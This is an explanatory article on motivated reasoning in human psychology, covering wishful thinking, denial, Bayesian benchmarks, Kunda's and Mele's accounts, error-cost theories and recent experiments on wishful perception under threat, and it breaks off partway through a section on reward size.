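# Motivated Reasoning: How Desires and Commitments Distort Belief

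## What is motivated reasoning, and how does it differ from other kinds of error?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which wanting to reach a conclusion affects whether a person reaches it, independently of the evidence. Social and political psychologists have done most of the research, studying opinions on topics such as capital punishment, gun control, climate change and COVID-19, but economists, philosophers and cognitive scientists have also contributed. When someone refuses to accept evidence, it can be hard to tell whether motivated reasoning is the cause, because stubbornness, dishonesty and ordinary prudence can all look the same from the outside.

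*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) introduces the subject with a person who craves a walk and so hopes it is not raining. She has both a belief and a desire about the weather, and these can fail in different ways. If she believes it is dry when it is raining, her belief is wrong and she should change it. Her desire for dry weather would be unmet, but there would be nothing wrong with it.

Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit, and they usually explain it with Elizabeth Anscombe's story of a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if the list and basket disagree, the shopper corrects the basket and the detective corrects his list. Beliefs, suspicions and expectations are like the detective's list, while desires, hopes and wishes are like the shopper's. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against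 direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, dispute that this contrast can explain what belief and desire are. Studying motivated reasoning requires only the weaker point that evidence about the weather bears on whether to believe it will rain, and wanting to go for a walk ordinarily does not. A motivated reasoner is like a detective who writes down "butter" because he wants the man to have bought butter.

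In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda defined a motive as any wish, desire or preference that concerns the outcome of a reasoning task, and divided motives into two kinds. An accuracy goal is a wish to reach the true conclusion, whatever it is. Experimenters create one by giving people more reason to avoid a wrong judgement without making any particular judgement more attractive, for instance by telling them they will have to justify their verdict to others. A directional goal is a wish to reach a particular conclusion, such as "it is dry".

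A person can want to be accurate and also want to reach a particular conclusion. Kunda describes a 1976 experiment by Ellen Berscheid and colleagues, in which participants watched a taped discussion among three people, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to the prospective date, remembered more about that person, and described their personality more favorably. The extra attention did not explain the extra liking. Kunda interprets this to mean that participants paid attention because they wanted to know what their date was really like, and judged the date generously because they wanted the date to be nice.

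*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a recent review, reports that researchers mostly reserve the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which a directional goal, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion, is strong and outweighs the goal of accuracy. Some political scientists have said that all reasoning is motivated, because accuracy is itself a motive. The narrower use makes sense, since a wish to be right doesn't favor any particular conclusion.

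### Wishful thinking, denial and tunnel vision

A motive can distort a belief as it forms, or it can later stop a belief the person already has from guiding a judgement or an action that it should guide.

Wishful thinking means judging a claim more likely because one wants it to be true. It distorts how people form beliefs. For example, someone hears a patter at the window and, because she wants to go for a walk, thinks dry weather is more likely than the sound warrants.

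Denial is the avoiding, rejecting, forgetting or non-use of evidence because it is unwelcome, and it can strike at either point. If the walker keeps away from the window, or dismisses the forecast as always wrong, she prevents an accurate belief from forming. If she read an hour ago that heavy rain was on its way, accepted it, and now leaves without a coat because she has not let herself think about it, the belief formed properly and then did no work. (Whether a person can in some sense know a thing and hide it from herself is an old dispute about self-deception.)

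Tunnel vision is a narrowing of attention to one goal or hypothesis that keeps the thinker from considering relevant alternatives. It often follows from a commitment, meaning a settled intention or adopted position that an agent does not reconsider at every step. A person who has decided to go for a walk thinks about the route, her shoes and the time of sunset. She would give a sensible answer if asked about the weather, but the question does not come up. The main failure here is in using what she already believes. Tunnel vision can also impair how people form beliefs, because they never assign a probability to a hypothesis that nobody raises. Kunda discusses a related idea from the psychologist Arie Kruglanski, who described reasoning as generating and testing hypotheses until the process "freezes" at some point. In his view, accuracy goals delay the freezing, and a wish for a specific conclusion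 affects where it happens.

### A benchmark: Bayes' rule

To call a belief distorted one needs some idea of what the undistorted belief would have been. The standard benchmark is Bayesian updating, which in its odds form is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a claim before the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the forecast gave a one-in-four chance of rain, so the prior odds are 1 to 3. The walker then hears a patter at the window. She would hear it with probability 0.6 if it is raining, and with probability 0.1 if it is dry, because of a leaking gutter. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. Multiplying the prior odds by 6 gives posterior odds of 6 to 3, or a two-in-three probability of rain.

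The calculation does not include her wish for a walk. A neighbour who hopes for rain because his garden is dry, but who has the same forecast and hears the same sound, should also arrive at 67 per cent. If the walker puts the noise down to the gutter because she dislikes the alternative, and treats the noise as only twice as likely in rain, she gets odds of 2 to 3 and a probability of 40 per cent. Her bias is the gap between 40 and 67 per cent. This measure does not assume that people do such sums in their heads, because, as Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020) argue in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Bayesian beliefs serve as the unbiased standard whatever the actual mental process may be.

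A desire can count as evidence that something will happen only when it helps to bring that thing about. A student who badly wants to pass, for example, has probably studied harder, so she may fairly consider that desire when judging her chances.

The proper role of desires is to guide the choice of what to do. Suppose that getting soaked is nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. If *p* is the probability of rain, the expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 9*p* and the expected loss from taking it is 1 − *p*, so the walker should take it whenever *p* exceeds one in ten. In general, if one error is *z* times as bad as the other, the probability above which it makes sense to guard against the worse error is 1/(1 + *z*). McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, derive a version of this threshold for people whose choices are somewhat noisy,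 and they point out that it drops fastest as the ratio first rises above one. Raising the ratio from one to three lowers the threshold from a half to a quarter, while tripling the ratio again lowers it only to a tenth. The walker and the gardener can therefore agree that the chance of rain is two in three and still act quite differently.

Rigoli's model departs from the benchmark at this point. In its first stage, an unconscious process computes Bayesian probabilities. In the second, it multiplies them by the payoffs of accepting each hypothesis, and the hypothesis with the highest expected value becomes the conscious belief. In one of his examples, a person's evidence gives climate change a probability of only 0.2. Accepting it is worth 10 to her if it is true and 2 if it is false, for an expected value of 10 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6. If accepting the rival view is worth 2, she ends up believing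 in climate change although her evidence favors the rival view four to one. Rigoli offers the model to clarify the theory and does not claim to have shown that minds work this way. In the model, the error is that payoffs enter before the belief is settled, when they should enter afterwards.

### Confirmation bias, lying and caution

Confirmation bias is a tendency to favour what one already believes, whether or not one likes it. A patient who is convinced that he is gravely ill and takes every twinge as proof shows confirmation bias about something he dreads. A parent who has no prior opinion about a new school but reads its brochure generously because the family has just moved next door shows motivated reasoning without confirmation bias. Simon and Read list the two as separate forms of bias in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*.

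The effects of preference and prior belief are hard to separate in practice, especially in politics, where people tend to believe what suits their side. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 attempt to do so by Jared Celniker and Peter Ditto. Participants reported whether they thought a policy was effective and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of a fictitious study of that policy, some knowing its results and others not. Both prior belief and preference contributed to biased judgements. This is decent evidence that preference adds to the effect of prior belief, though a sceptic can reply that people may have come to believe in the policy because they favoured it, or the other way round, and that asking about the two separately does not remove that earlier influence.

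Lying is easier to separate from motivated reasoning in principle, because a motivated reasoner believes what she says. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" to describe this state of mind. Motivated reasoners try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they do not notice that they are drawing on only part of what they know, or that with a different goal they might have built the opposite case. Their sincerity matters for how one responds to them, because unlike liars they have no hidden true opinion to confess. The distinction also complicates research, since a questionnaire records what people say they believe, and some of them may be shading their answers.

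Reasonable caution requires no false belief. Efferson and colleagues give the example of a woman in a forest who sees something long, dark and thin, and steps around it. She may correctly believe it is probably a stick and still be right to avoid it, because mistaking a snake for a stick is much worse than the opposite mistake. They also imagine a bet that pays $10,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise costs a dollar. Someone who takes it looks too optimistic, since he will lose 99 times in 100, but he knows the odds and is making an excellent bet, worth about $99 on average.

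Behavior is thus a poor guide to belief. McKay and Efferson show that people may strongly avoid one kind of error because they estimate the danger to be higher, because they expect the error to do more harm, because they are more confident that one error is more harmful than the other, or through some combination of these. An experimenter who wants to demonstrate motivated belief therefore has to measure the belief itself.

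### From Bacon to the replications

The observation that people tend to believe what they want to believe is at least four centuries old. In *The New Organon* (1620), Francis Bacon wrote that "what a man had rather were true he more readily believes", and added that people reject sober things because they narrow hope. In another passage he described how the understanding, once it has settled on an opinion, bends everything else to support it, whether it settled there because the opinion was generally accepted or because it was pleasing. In modern terms, he was describing confirmation bias and motivated reasoning together.

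Experimental work grew largely out of Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, published in 1957. Festinger proposed that holding inconsistent thoughts is unpleasant and that people try to relieve the discomfort, often by changing one of the thoughts. In his best-known experiment, with Merrill Carlsmith, participants told someone that a boring task had been very enjoyable. Their own attitude to the task then moved towards what they had said, from about −0.45 to 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5.

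Some psychologists doubted that these effects required a motive, and by the 1970s their criticism had become intense. In the 1960s, Daryl Bem suggested that people have limited access to their own attitudes and infer them from their own behavior. Others made a similar argument about why people take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. Someone who expects to succeed will find success unsurprising and look for an outside cause when she fails, with no wish involved. Defenders of dissonance theory had one good reply to Bem, which was that participants' attitudes shifted only when they felt unease that they could not attribute to another source. But by the early 1980s, some theorists had concluded that experiments could not settle the dispute over self-serving explanations, because either side could account for any result. In a 1990 article, Kunda tried to get past this deadlock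 by proposing that motives work through ordinary thinking, by influencing which memories and rules a person uses.

Two pieces of evidence from dissonance research now look much weaker. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that a small group awaiting a flood and a rescue by flying saucers became more fervent, and began recruiting, after neither arrived. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, found that the leader recanted, the group dissolved and its efforts to win converts stopped. The second is an experiment in which people write an essay against their own opinion. According to dissonance theory, they should change their minds more if they feel free to refuse. A 1983 study with ten people per group found a very large effect. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment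 with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories and found no significant difference in attitude change between those given a free choice and those given little choice.

Writing the essay shifted attitudes compared with writing on a neutral subject, but this would also be expected if people were simply persuaded by arguments they had just composed. The result is also relevant to Kunda's case, because she had cited the absence of attitude change under low choice as a reason to doubt a purely cognitive explanation. Her broader argument draws on many other kinds of study and does not depend on this one.

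### What the concept leaves unclear

Hutmacher and colleagues consider the basic effect robust but the concept unfinished. They are unsure, for example, what kind of preference is needed to bias reasoning. Kunda allowed any preference, while others think a preference matters only to the extent that it involves a person's sense of who she is. A coffee drinker who doubts a study that finds coffee harmful may be protecting a pleasure or her idea of herself as a coffee drinker, and her doubts would look the same in either case. Researchers have reported similar biases in abstract learning tasks unrelated to the self, which is evidence against the narrower view, but nobody yet knows whether the same mechanism causes them.

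A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a symptom. Both avoiding the other side's arguments and studying them closely to refute them look like motivated reasoning. If both count, a finding that people seek out unwelcome information, or remember it well, is hard to count as evidence against the theory. Hutmacher and colleagues therefore think the clearest evidence comes from how people evaluate information once they encounter it.

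Even there, it is often unclear what an unbiased answer would be, and whether a lopsided one is irrational or fairly reflects what the person already had reason to believe. When participants rate the strength of a study on a seven-point scale, for example, no rating is the correct one. The patter at the window was easier to judge only because the example gave the probabilities.

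## By what steps can a desire change a belief?

Psychologists usually think that a desire changes a belief indirectly, by affecting how a person handles evidence. Few think that people can believe something simply by wanting to. A desire can influence which question a person asks, what she remembers, where she looks for evidence, how closely she examines it, how much weight she gives it, and when she stops looking.

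The philosopher Alfred Mele illustrates several of these routes with invented cases. In one, from *When Are We Self-Deceived?* (Mele, 2012), a journal rejects Rex's article, and he decides that the referees misunderstood two complex points. When he rereads their comments a few days later, in a calmer mood, he sees that they were right and that he had given unwelcome evidence too little weight. Sid, who wants his classmate Roz to love him, counts unwelcome evidence in his favour. When she turns down his invitations and mentions her boyfriend, he concludes that she is playing hard to get. Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died, lingers over photographs in which he dotes on her and comes to believe that she was his favourite. Betty, a campaign worker who hears that her candidate is sexist, checks his voting record and asks her colleagues about him, and so misses better evidence elsewhere.

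None of these people first knows the truth and then hides it from themselves. Beth looks at certain photographs because they are pleasant. Mele argues that ordinary self-deception needs no plan to deceive, because a desire can make some facts more vivid than others, and people notice and recall vivid facts more easily.

### What comes to mind

Kunda proposed that motives influence which memories and rules people use, and she gave memory the central role. She added that people combine these memories and rules into new beliefs that further support the conclusion they want. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall past successes more readily than failures, and may also work out a theory of why her personality suits academic life.

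The most direct evidence comes from experiments that Kunda ran with Rasyid Sanitioso and Geoffrey Fong. They led some participants to see introversion as desirable and others extraversion, then asked for memories of relevant behavior. Those with reason to want to be introverts recalled more introverted memories and tended to report them first. In a second study, such participants were also quicker to recall introverted memories and slower to recall extraverted ones. The speeds matter because participants might have chosen which memories to report to look good, but would have had more trouble faking how fast the memories came. Kunda acknowledged that emotion could have slowed some responses, though that would not explain why people recalled different numbers of memories.

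Kunda suggested that a desire might produce this pattern only by prompting a question. A person who would like to be outgoing asks herself "Am I outgoing?", and people who test an idea tend to look for cases that fit it. In a 1979 experiment by Mark Snyder and Nancy Cantor, participants read a long description of someone's behavior. Days later, some judged whether that person would suit a job for an extravert, and others judged whether the person would suit a job for an introvert. Both groups mostly reported facts that made the person suitable for the job they were considering, although they had no evident reason to want either answer.

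If Kunda's suggestion is right, a wish and an expectation could bias thinking through the same process, and the wish would matter only at the first step. She also described a stronger possibility, in which the wish keeps the person searching for a reason to believe what they want. Someone who dislikes a study asks whether the method is faulty, then whether the researcher is incompetent, then whether the results are weak, until they find a reason to dismiss it. Kunda thought the experiments available in 1990 were not enough to tell which possibility was correct.

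### The need for a reasonable case

People in these experiments rarely believe whatever would suit them best. Kunda argued that this is because they still need a case that would persuade an outsider. In an experiment she ran with William Klein, participants saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions and expected to play a trivia game with him or against him. His future partners rated his ability more highly than his future opponents did, but even the opponents thought him better than average. The opponents could not deny his score, so they adjusted the beliefs that determined how impressive it was. They gave higher estimates than the partners did of how well the average student would do on such questions and of how much luck mattered.

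Klein and Kunda assigned the roles at random, so prior differences in belief between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result. Many studies of motivated reasoning lack this advantage because they compare people who already hold different views.

A person also needs information from which to build a case. Allen Omoto and Eugene Borgida told participants about a woman's tastes in food, colours and similar matters. When the woman was white, white men who expected to date her liked her no more than men who expected only a brief meeting. Earlier dating experiments had given people much richer information and found that they judged a prospective date generously. Kunda took the contrast to mean that a list of favourite foods gives a hopeful person no basis for a favourable judgement. That is a reasonable reading, although a single null result could have other causes.

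Kunda inferred that people consult what they know, because their knowledge limits what they can bring themselves to believe, but that they consult only part of it, because their conclusions are still biased. She conceded that the limits could have another source, such as a compromise between wanting a new opinion and wanting to keep the old one, and she called the case for her mechanism "by no means ironclad". Her account implies that a person with a lot at stake may think harder in order to be accurate and, as a result, find better arguments for what she already wanted to believe. Kunda suspected that trying to be accurate often increases bias in this way when people also want to reach a particular conclusion, but nobody had seriously tested the idea when she wrote.

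### How hard people look at bad news

Kunda's 1987 caffeine study concerns the next step, in which a person decides what to make of the evidence they have. Mele (1997) describes the study in full in *Real self-deception*. Seventy-five women and 86 men, all undergraduates, read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of fibrocystic disease, and associating advanced stages of the disease with breast cancer. The article said that caffeine did this by raising the concentration of a substance called cAMP in the breast. Participants then rated on a six-point scale how convinced they were of each link.

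Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Men served as a comparison group because the article did not threaten them. Among men, heavy consumers were if anything slightly more convinced. In another version, which described a fairly modest health risk, the women who consumed a lot of caffeine were as convinced as the others.

Kunda could not assign people to be coffee drinkers, so the women may have differed in what they already believed. A woman who has drunk coffee for years without trouble has a little evidence against the article that a man does not have. The milder version helps to answer this objection because it gave her less to fear if the article was true, while her years of good health would count against a modest risk too.

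Mele points out that the heavy consumers may have doubted the article because they scrutinised it harder than anyone else, or because they read it carelessly and missed its force. A later study by Kunda and Bonnie Sherman gives some support to the first explanation. Participants read a detailed report which found that caffeine either promoted or hindered a serious disease. Those with reason to dislike the result listed fewer strengths in the method and rated various aspects of it as less sound. They still distinguished its stronger aspects from its weaker ones, which suggests that they had read with care. But Sherman and Kunda also found that people gave close, critical scrutiny to the implausible claim that caffeine might be good for them, so surprise can prompt the same scrutiny as threat.

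In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez measured scrutiny by what people did. They told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Participants put saliva on a test strip and waited to see whether it changed colour. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed. Some were told that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Those with the bad result took longer to decide that the test was finished and were more likely to repeat it. They also rated the test as less accurate and mentioned more irregularities in their recent lives that might have affected it. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert describes the saliva test in a newspaper column, quoted in the Decision Science News blog post *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*.

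Ditto and Lopez found a similar pattern when participants assessed a student's intelligence by turning over cards, each with one piece of unflattering information. People who liked the student kept turning cards in search of something better, while those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day", as Gilbert put it, quoted in Decision Science News.

The medical result can also be explained without desire. Suppose a participant thinks that one person in twenty has the deficiency, and that a bad result is ten times as likely if she has it as if she doesn't, with the reverse true of a good result. A bad result then raises her probability of having the deficiency to only about 34 per cent, whereas a good result leaves her more than 99 per cent sure that she is healthy. Anyone who cared about the answer would retest after a bad result but not after a good one. To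 show that desire matters, an experimenter has to make the welcome and unwelcome answers equally believable at the start.

### Evidence as a running total

Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot (2019), in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation*, designed a game with this problem in mind. Eighty-four participants watched telephones and televisions pass along a conveyor belt and decided whether they were in a telephone factory, which made mostly telephones, or a television factory, which made mostly televisions. They could watch for as long as they liked, and they gained points for a correct answer and lost points for a wrong one. Each participant had also "invested" in one kind of factory, and received a bonus when a round took place there and a penalty when it took place in the other. The bonus and penalty did not depend on the answer, so participants had a reason to hope they were in one factory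 but no reason to say so unless they believed it.

Participants nevertheless chose the desirable factory 53.7 per cent of the time, more often than they were in it. They mistook the undesirable factory for the desirable one in 31 per cent of the rounds they spent there, and made the opposite mistake in 25 per cent. They also stopped watching sooner, and on weaker evidence, when they reached the answer they wanted. A second study with 92 participants produced the same pattern.

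To find out how the bias arose, Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a decision as a noisy running total. The total starts between two boundaries, one for each answer, and moves up or down as evidence comes in. The person answers when it reaches a boundary. The total's average speed is called the drift rate. A desire could move the starting point closer to the answer the person wants, so that less evidence is needed to reach it, or change the drift rate, so that the total moves faster towards that answer than towards the other.

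The model fitted best when it included both biases. On a scale where 0.5 is neutral, the average starting point was 0.512, and 62 per cent of participants started out leaning towards the desirable factory. The drift-rate bias was more common, with 87 per cent of participants accumulating evidence faster when they were in the desirable factory. When the researchers fitted the model to half the rounds, it predicted the other half modestly better than a model without any role for desire.

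A calculation shows why it matters which of the two biases a person has. Suppose Rex begins with even odds that his article is sound, and six independent readers report on it. A favourable report is three times as likely if the article is sound, and an unfavourable one is three times as likely if it is not. If three reports are favourable and three are unfavourable, he should multiply his odds by 3 three times and divide them by 3 three times, which leaves them even, at a probability of 0.50.

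Now suppose Rex gives unfavourable reports only half their proper weight. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so halving it replaces the ratio of 3 with its square root, about 1.73. His odds become 27 divided by 1.73 × 1.73 × 1.73, or about 5.2 to 1, a probability of 0.84. He has taken every report into account and adjusted his belief in the right direction each time.

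The table compares this with a different bias, in which Rex starts out too hopeful, at odds of 3 to 1, but weighs every report correctly.

| Reports received | No bias | Hopeful start, equal weights | Even start, bad reports at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 3 good, 3 bad | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 6 good, 6 bad | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 4 good, 6 bad | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
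| 8 good, 12 bad | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.90 |

If Rex merely starts out hopeful, evidence that is mostly bad soon corrects him. With unequal weights, the same evidence makes him more and more confident of something false, and he will lean the right way only if bad reports outnumber good ones by more than two to one. Gesiarz and colleagues make the same point about their participants. A biased starting point alone would lead people to make hasty errors and correct them with time, but a biased rate can make the error grow as evidence accumulates.

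Their best-fitting model differs slightly from Rex's arithmetic. It adds a fixed amount to the drift rate in the desirable factory, however strong or weak the evidence is. Versions in which desirability changed the effect of the evidence fitted less well. This fixed addition also builds up over time, but sufficiently one-sided evidence will outweigh it.

### Guarding against the costlier mistake

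Another family of theories starts from the harm of being wrong. Mele calls one of them the FTL theory, after the psychologists Friedrich, Trope and Liberman. On this theory, a person stops testing a hypothesis when she is confident enough to believe or disbelieve it. The confidence she needs to believe it is the acceptance threshold, and the confidence she needs to disbelieve it is the rejection threshold. Each threshold depends mainly on how harmful it would be to reach that conclusion wrongly, compared with the effort of gathering more information. If wrongly believing something would do little harm, she will believe it on weak evidence.

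Mele values the theory partly because it also explains unwelcome beliefs. A jealous husband may conclude on slight evidence that his wife is having an affair, even though he wants her to be faithful. His greatest fear may be that he will trust her wrongly and so do nothing to save the marriage. If so, he will need very little evidence to suspect her and a great deal to be reassured.

Another of Mele's examples concerns Gordon, a CIA officer accused of being a double agent. *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* (Lynch, 2022) uses it to examine the theory. Gordon's parents and his colleagues have roughly the same evidence, and all of them hope that he is innocent. His parents would lose little by wrongly believing him innocent, but might ruin their relationship with him by wrongly believing him guilty. His colleagues could be in danger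 if they wrongly trusted him. The theory therefore predicts that his parents will lean towards believing him innocent and his colleagues towards believing him guilty.

Lynch objects to Mele's counting the parents' distress among the harms of wrongly believing that Gordon is guilty. The parents would be just as distressed if the belief were true. Because the distress comes from the belief itself, a theory about the harms of error does not obviously cover it.

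Rigoli's two-stage model also takes such losses into account. An unconscious Bayesian stage first supplies the probabilities, and the view with the higher expected value then becomes the conscious belief. Rigoli defines the person's confidence as the difference between the two expected values, which is 3.6 − 2 = 1.6 in the earlier climate example.

Two more of his characters, Jack and James, show how far values can move a belief from the evidence. For Jack, accepting either view is worth 5 if it is right and 2 if it is wrong. If *p* is the probability of climate change after the first stage, accepting it is worth 2 + 3*p* and rejecting it is worth 5 − 3*p*. The two are equal when *p* is one half, so Jack believes whichever view is more probable. James has the same values, plus a bonus *R* for keeping his existing belief in climate change, whether or not it is true. Rigoli suggests that such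 a bonus could arise because people who change their minds appear less confident and so persuade others less. James will keep his belief as long as *p* is above 0.5 − *R*/6. With a bonus of 1.5, he keeps it at any probability above a quarter, and with a bonus greater than 3, no evidence could change his mind.

Raising the stakes for accuracy weakens the effect. If being right were worth 17 to James instead of 5, a bonus of 1.5 would lower his threshold only to 0.45. Rigoli also assumes that values level off as payoffs grow, so that an offer of a billion dollars would not make someone believe Vladimir Putin is the president of the United States.

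The model gives no role to hoping for an outcome, the kind of desire with which discussions of motivated reasoning usually begin. A woman who hopes for dry weather will be pleased if it is dry, whatever she believed beforehand. Her pleasure adds the same amount to the value of both beliefs, so it gives her no reason to prefer either one. Rigoli regards this as a strength of the model because he thinks the research is mixed on whether people overestimate the chance of what they want. But the factory game is hard for his model to explain. The bonus for being in the desirable factory was the same whatever participants answered, so on his model it should have made no difference, but it did. He could explain the result by supposing that people enjoy believing they are in the better factory, which would give that belief a value of its own.

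Rigoli relies more on an experiment by Adam Harris and colleagues (2009). Participants read about an orchard where some apples were deadly, and estimated the chance that a child who ate apples there would pick a poisonous one. Some learned that the child's father would hear their estimate and could build a fence, while others learned that he could do nothing. The first group gave higher estimates. Underestimating the danger could do harm only if the father could act on the estimate, so Rigoli takes the difference as evidence that the consequences of a mistake influence belief.

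### Is the result a belief?

The participants in the orchard study may simply have been careful about what they told the father. Someone who thinks the risk is small can still give a higher figure if she knows that a low one might lead to a child's death. Philosophers distinguish belief from acceptance, which means taking something for granted for the purposes of a plan or a role. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent while believing he is guilty.

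Lynch argues that error-cost theories probably describe acceptance rather than belief. He compares the theories' examples with one from the philosopher Michael Bratman, in which a man planning a building project assumes that every contractor will charge the top of the estimated range, because running out of money halfway through would be a disaster. If someone offered him a prize for the closest guess at the final cost, he would use a lower figure. Lynch notes that people can choose what to accept, can accept something in one setting and not in another, and may do so because it is useful, whereas belief is supposed to depend on evidence. Gordon's colleagues could likewise think that he is probably innocent and treat him as guilty to be safe.

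The arithmetic of thresholds supports Lynch up to a point. Suppose a woman starts at even odds and weighs every item correctly, with each item again favouring one side by a likelihood ratio of 3. She accepts a welcome claim once the odds reach 3 to 1 in its favour, but rejects it only when they reach 27 to 1 against. If the claim is false, so that three-quarters of the items count against it, she will still accept it about 33 per cent of the time. If it is true, she will reject it only 2.5 per cent of the time. Her probabilities are accurate even though she is much more likely to accept a false claim than to reject a true one. She accepts the claim at a probability of 0.75, and over many such claims, half of them true, three-quarters of those she accepted would be true. Her beliefs go wrong only if she then treats the matter as certain.

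Rigoli's model is harder to classify. The output of its second stage resembles acceptance because it is a choice between options, made partly for their payoffs. Its measure of confidence, such as the 1.6 in the climate example, is a difference in value, not a probability. But Rigoli defines belief as a conscious state of accepting a hypothesis with some degree of confidence, and supposes that the person is unaware of having chosen and experiences the result as true. The builder, by contrast, knows he is being cautious. That people lose sight of the first-stage probability is an assumption of the model.

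Lynch's objection is weaker against another part of Mele's view, that fear of a particular mistake also changes how people test a hypothesis. Parents who dread wrongly condemning their son may look mainly for signs of his innocence and read neutral facts in his favour, without deciding to be cautious. They would then sincerely believe he is very likely innocent, and would probably bet on it, because their evidence has become one-sided.

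## Do people think something likelier because they want it?

Someone who sincerely believes what she hopes for should be willing to bet on it, so the most informative experiments ask people how likely something is and pay them for accuracy. Researchers have used such experiments to look for wishful thinking and for asymmetric updating, which means changing a belief more after good news than after equally informative bad news, or the reverse. A person can show one without the other. For example, someone who starts out too hopeful may still weigh all her evidence fairly.

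### Predictions and probabilities

In a 2007 meta-analysis, Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl combined the results of many earlier studies. They found that desire affected what people predicted, but not their confidence or the probabilities they gave, according to a summary in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024).

For example, a football supporter who gives her team exactly a 50 per cent chance has no better reason to predict a loss than a win, so she may as well predict the win. Hope then affects her prediction without changing the probability she assigns. The factory game in the previous section recorded only which factory people chose, so hope may have decided some close calls there too, although the fitted model suggested that it also affected how people accumulated evidence.

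Other laboratory results conflict. Guy Mayraz found wishful thinking in an unpublished study, but Samir Huseynov and colleagues later found apparent pessimism. Alexander Coutts found wishful thinking in one of three tasks. Emily Balcetis and David Dunning showed people a figure that could be read as either "B" or "13" and told them one of the two would get them a drink they preferred. People tended to see the one they wanted. But the figure had no correct reading, so the experimenters could not pay for accuracy, and participants may have thought their answer would decide which drink they got.

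Most of these experiments offered people something pleasant. Engelmann and his colleagues suspected that a threat would have more effect.

### Shocks and losses

The researchers ran five experiments with 1,714 people in total. The first took place in a laboratory in Amsterdam with 60 people. The experimenters attached an electrode to one of each person's wrists and adjusted the shock until the person rated it at 7 to 9 out of 10 for pain. A striped patch then appeared on a screen for 150 milliseconds, tilted to the left or the right. Participants reported the direction and how confident they were.

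If the patch tilted in the dangerous direction rather than the safe one, the participant had a one-in-three chance of a shock within the next eight seconds. Her answer had no effect on the shock, so she had a reason to hope for the safe direction but no reason to report it unless she had seen it.

The experimenters measured wishful thinking by subtracting accuracy on dangerous patterns from accuracy on safe ones. Someone who correctly identified 80 per cent of the safe patterns and 70 per cent of the dangerous ones would score 10, and someone who always gave the safe answer would score 100. The dangerous direction changed during the experiment, so a habit of answering "left" would cancel out.

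The next three experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a possible loss of money.

| Experiment | People | What they judged | Threat | Wishful thinking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Tilt of one striped patch | Electric shock | 4.1 |
| 2 | 221 | Tilt of one striped patch | Loss of £0.10 or £5 | 16.5 |
| 3 | 426 | Whether eight patches came from a left-leaning or right-leaning set | Loss of £1 | 4.3 |
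| 4 | 407 | Whether most of 100 dots were blue or red | Loss of £1 | 8.5 |

All four effects were statistically significant. On average, people identified 78.1 per cent of safe patterns and 69.8 per cent of dangerous ones. Guessing would have given 50 per cent, so the margin above chance was almost a third smaller for dangerous patterns.

The first experiment also addresses the doubt about probabilities, because its payments depended on participants' stated confidence. The computer drew a random number between 50 and 100. A participant whose stated confidence was at least that high won a prize if her answer was right. If her stated confidence was lower, she won the prize with a probability equal to the number drawn. Someone who is 70 per cent sure does best by saying 70, since a higher figure could leave her betting on her own answer when the lottery offered better odds.

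Participants' stated confidence was biased by about as much as their accuracy. On average, they gave the dangerous direction a probability of 48.57 per cent, when the true figure was 50. This small but statistically significant gap counts against the explanation, discussed in the previous section, that people simply demand more evidence before accepting an unwelcome answer. Someone who did only that would make more mistakes in one direction, but her probabilities could still be right on average.

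Engelmann and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was that participants came to think their answers caused the losses. When asked afterwards, 81 per cent correctly said that only the pattern mattered, and their wishful thinking still averaged 8.3 points, slightly less than the 9.7 points among everyone else. The second was that fear made people answer more randomly. This should have reduced accuracy most on easy patterns, where people could clearly see the danger, but the bias was larger on hard ones. Accuracy without a threat also fell between accuracy on safe patterns and on dangerous ones, as it should if the threat pushed people towards the safe answer.

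#### Ambiguity, pay and the size of the loss

In all four experiments, people were more biased when the pattern was harder to identify. With the shocks, wishful thinking was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 points for the hardest, and only the last figure was statistically significant.

In Experiment 2, a larger reward for a correct answer did not reduce wishful thinking. The bias was 16.6 points when a correct answer could earn £0.10 and 17.0 points when it could earn £8. If people weighed the comfort of a false belief against the money it could lose them, the higher reward should have reduced the bias. Participants took longer over the better-paid answers and reported concentrating harder, so they had noticed the difference in reward. But the patch disappeared too quickly for extra effort to make them more accurate.

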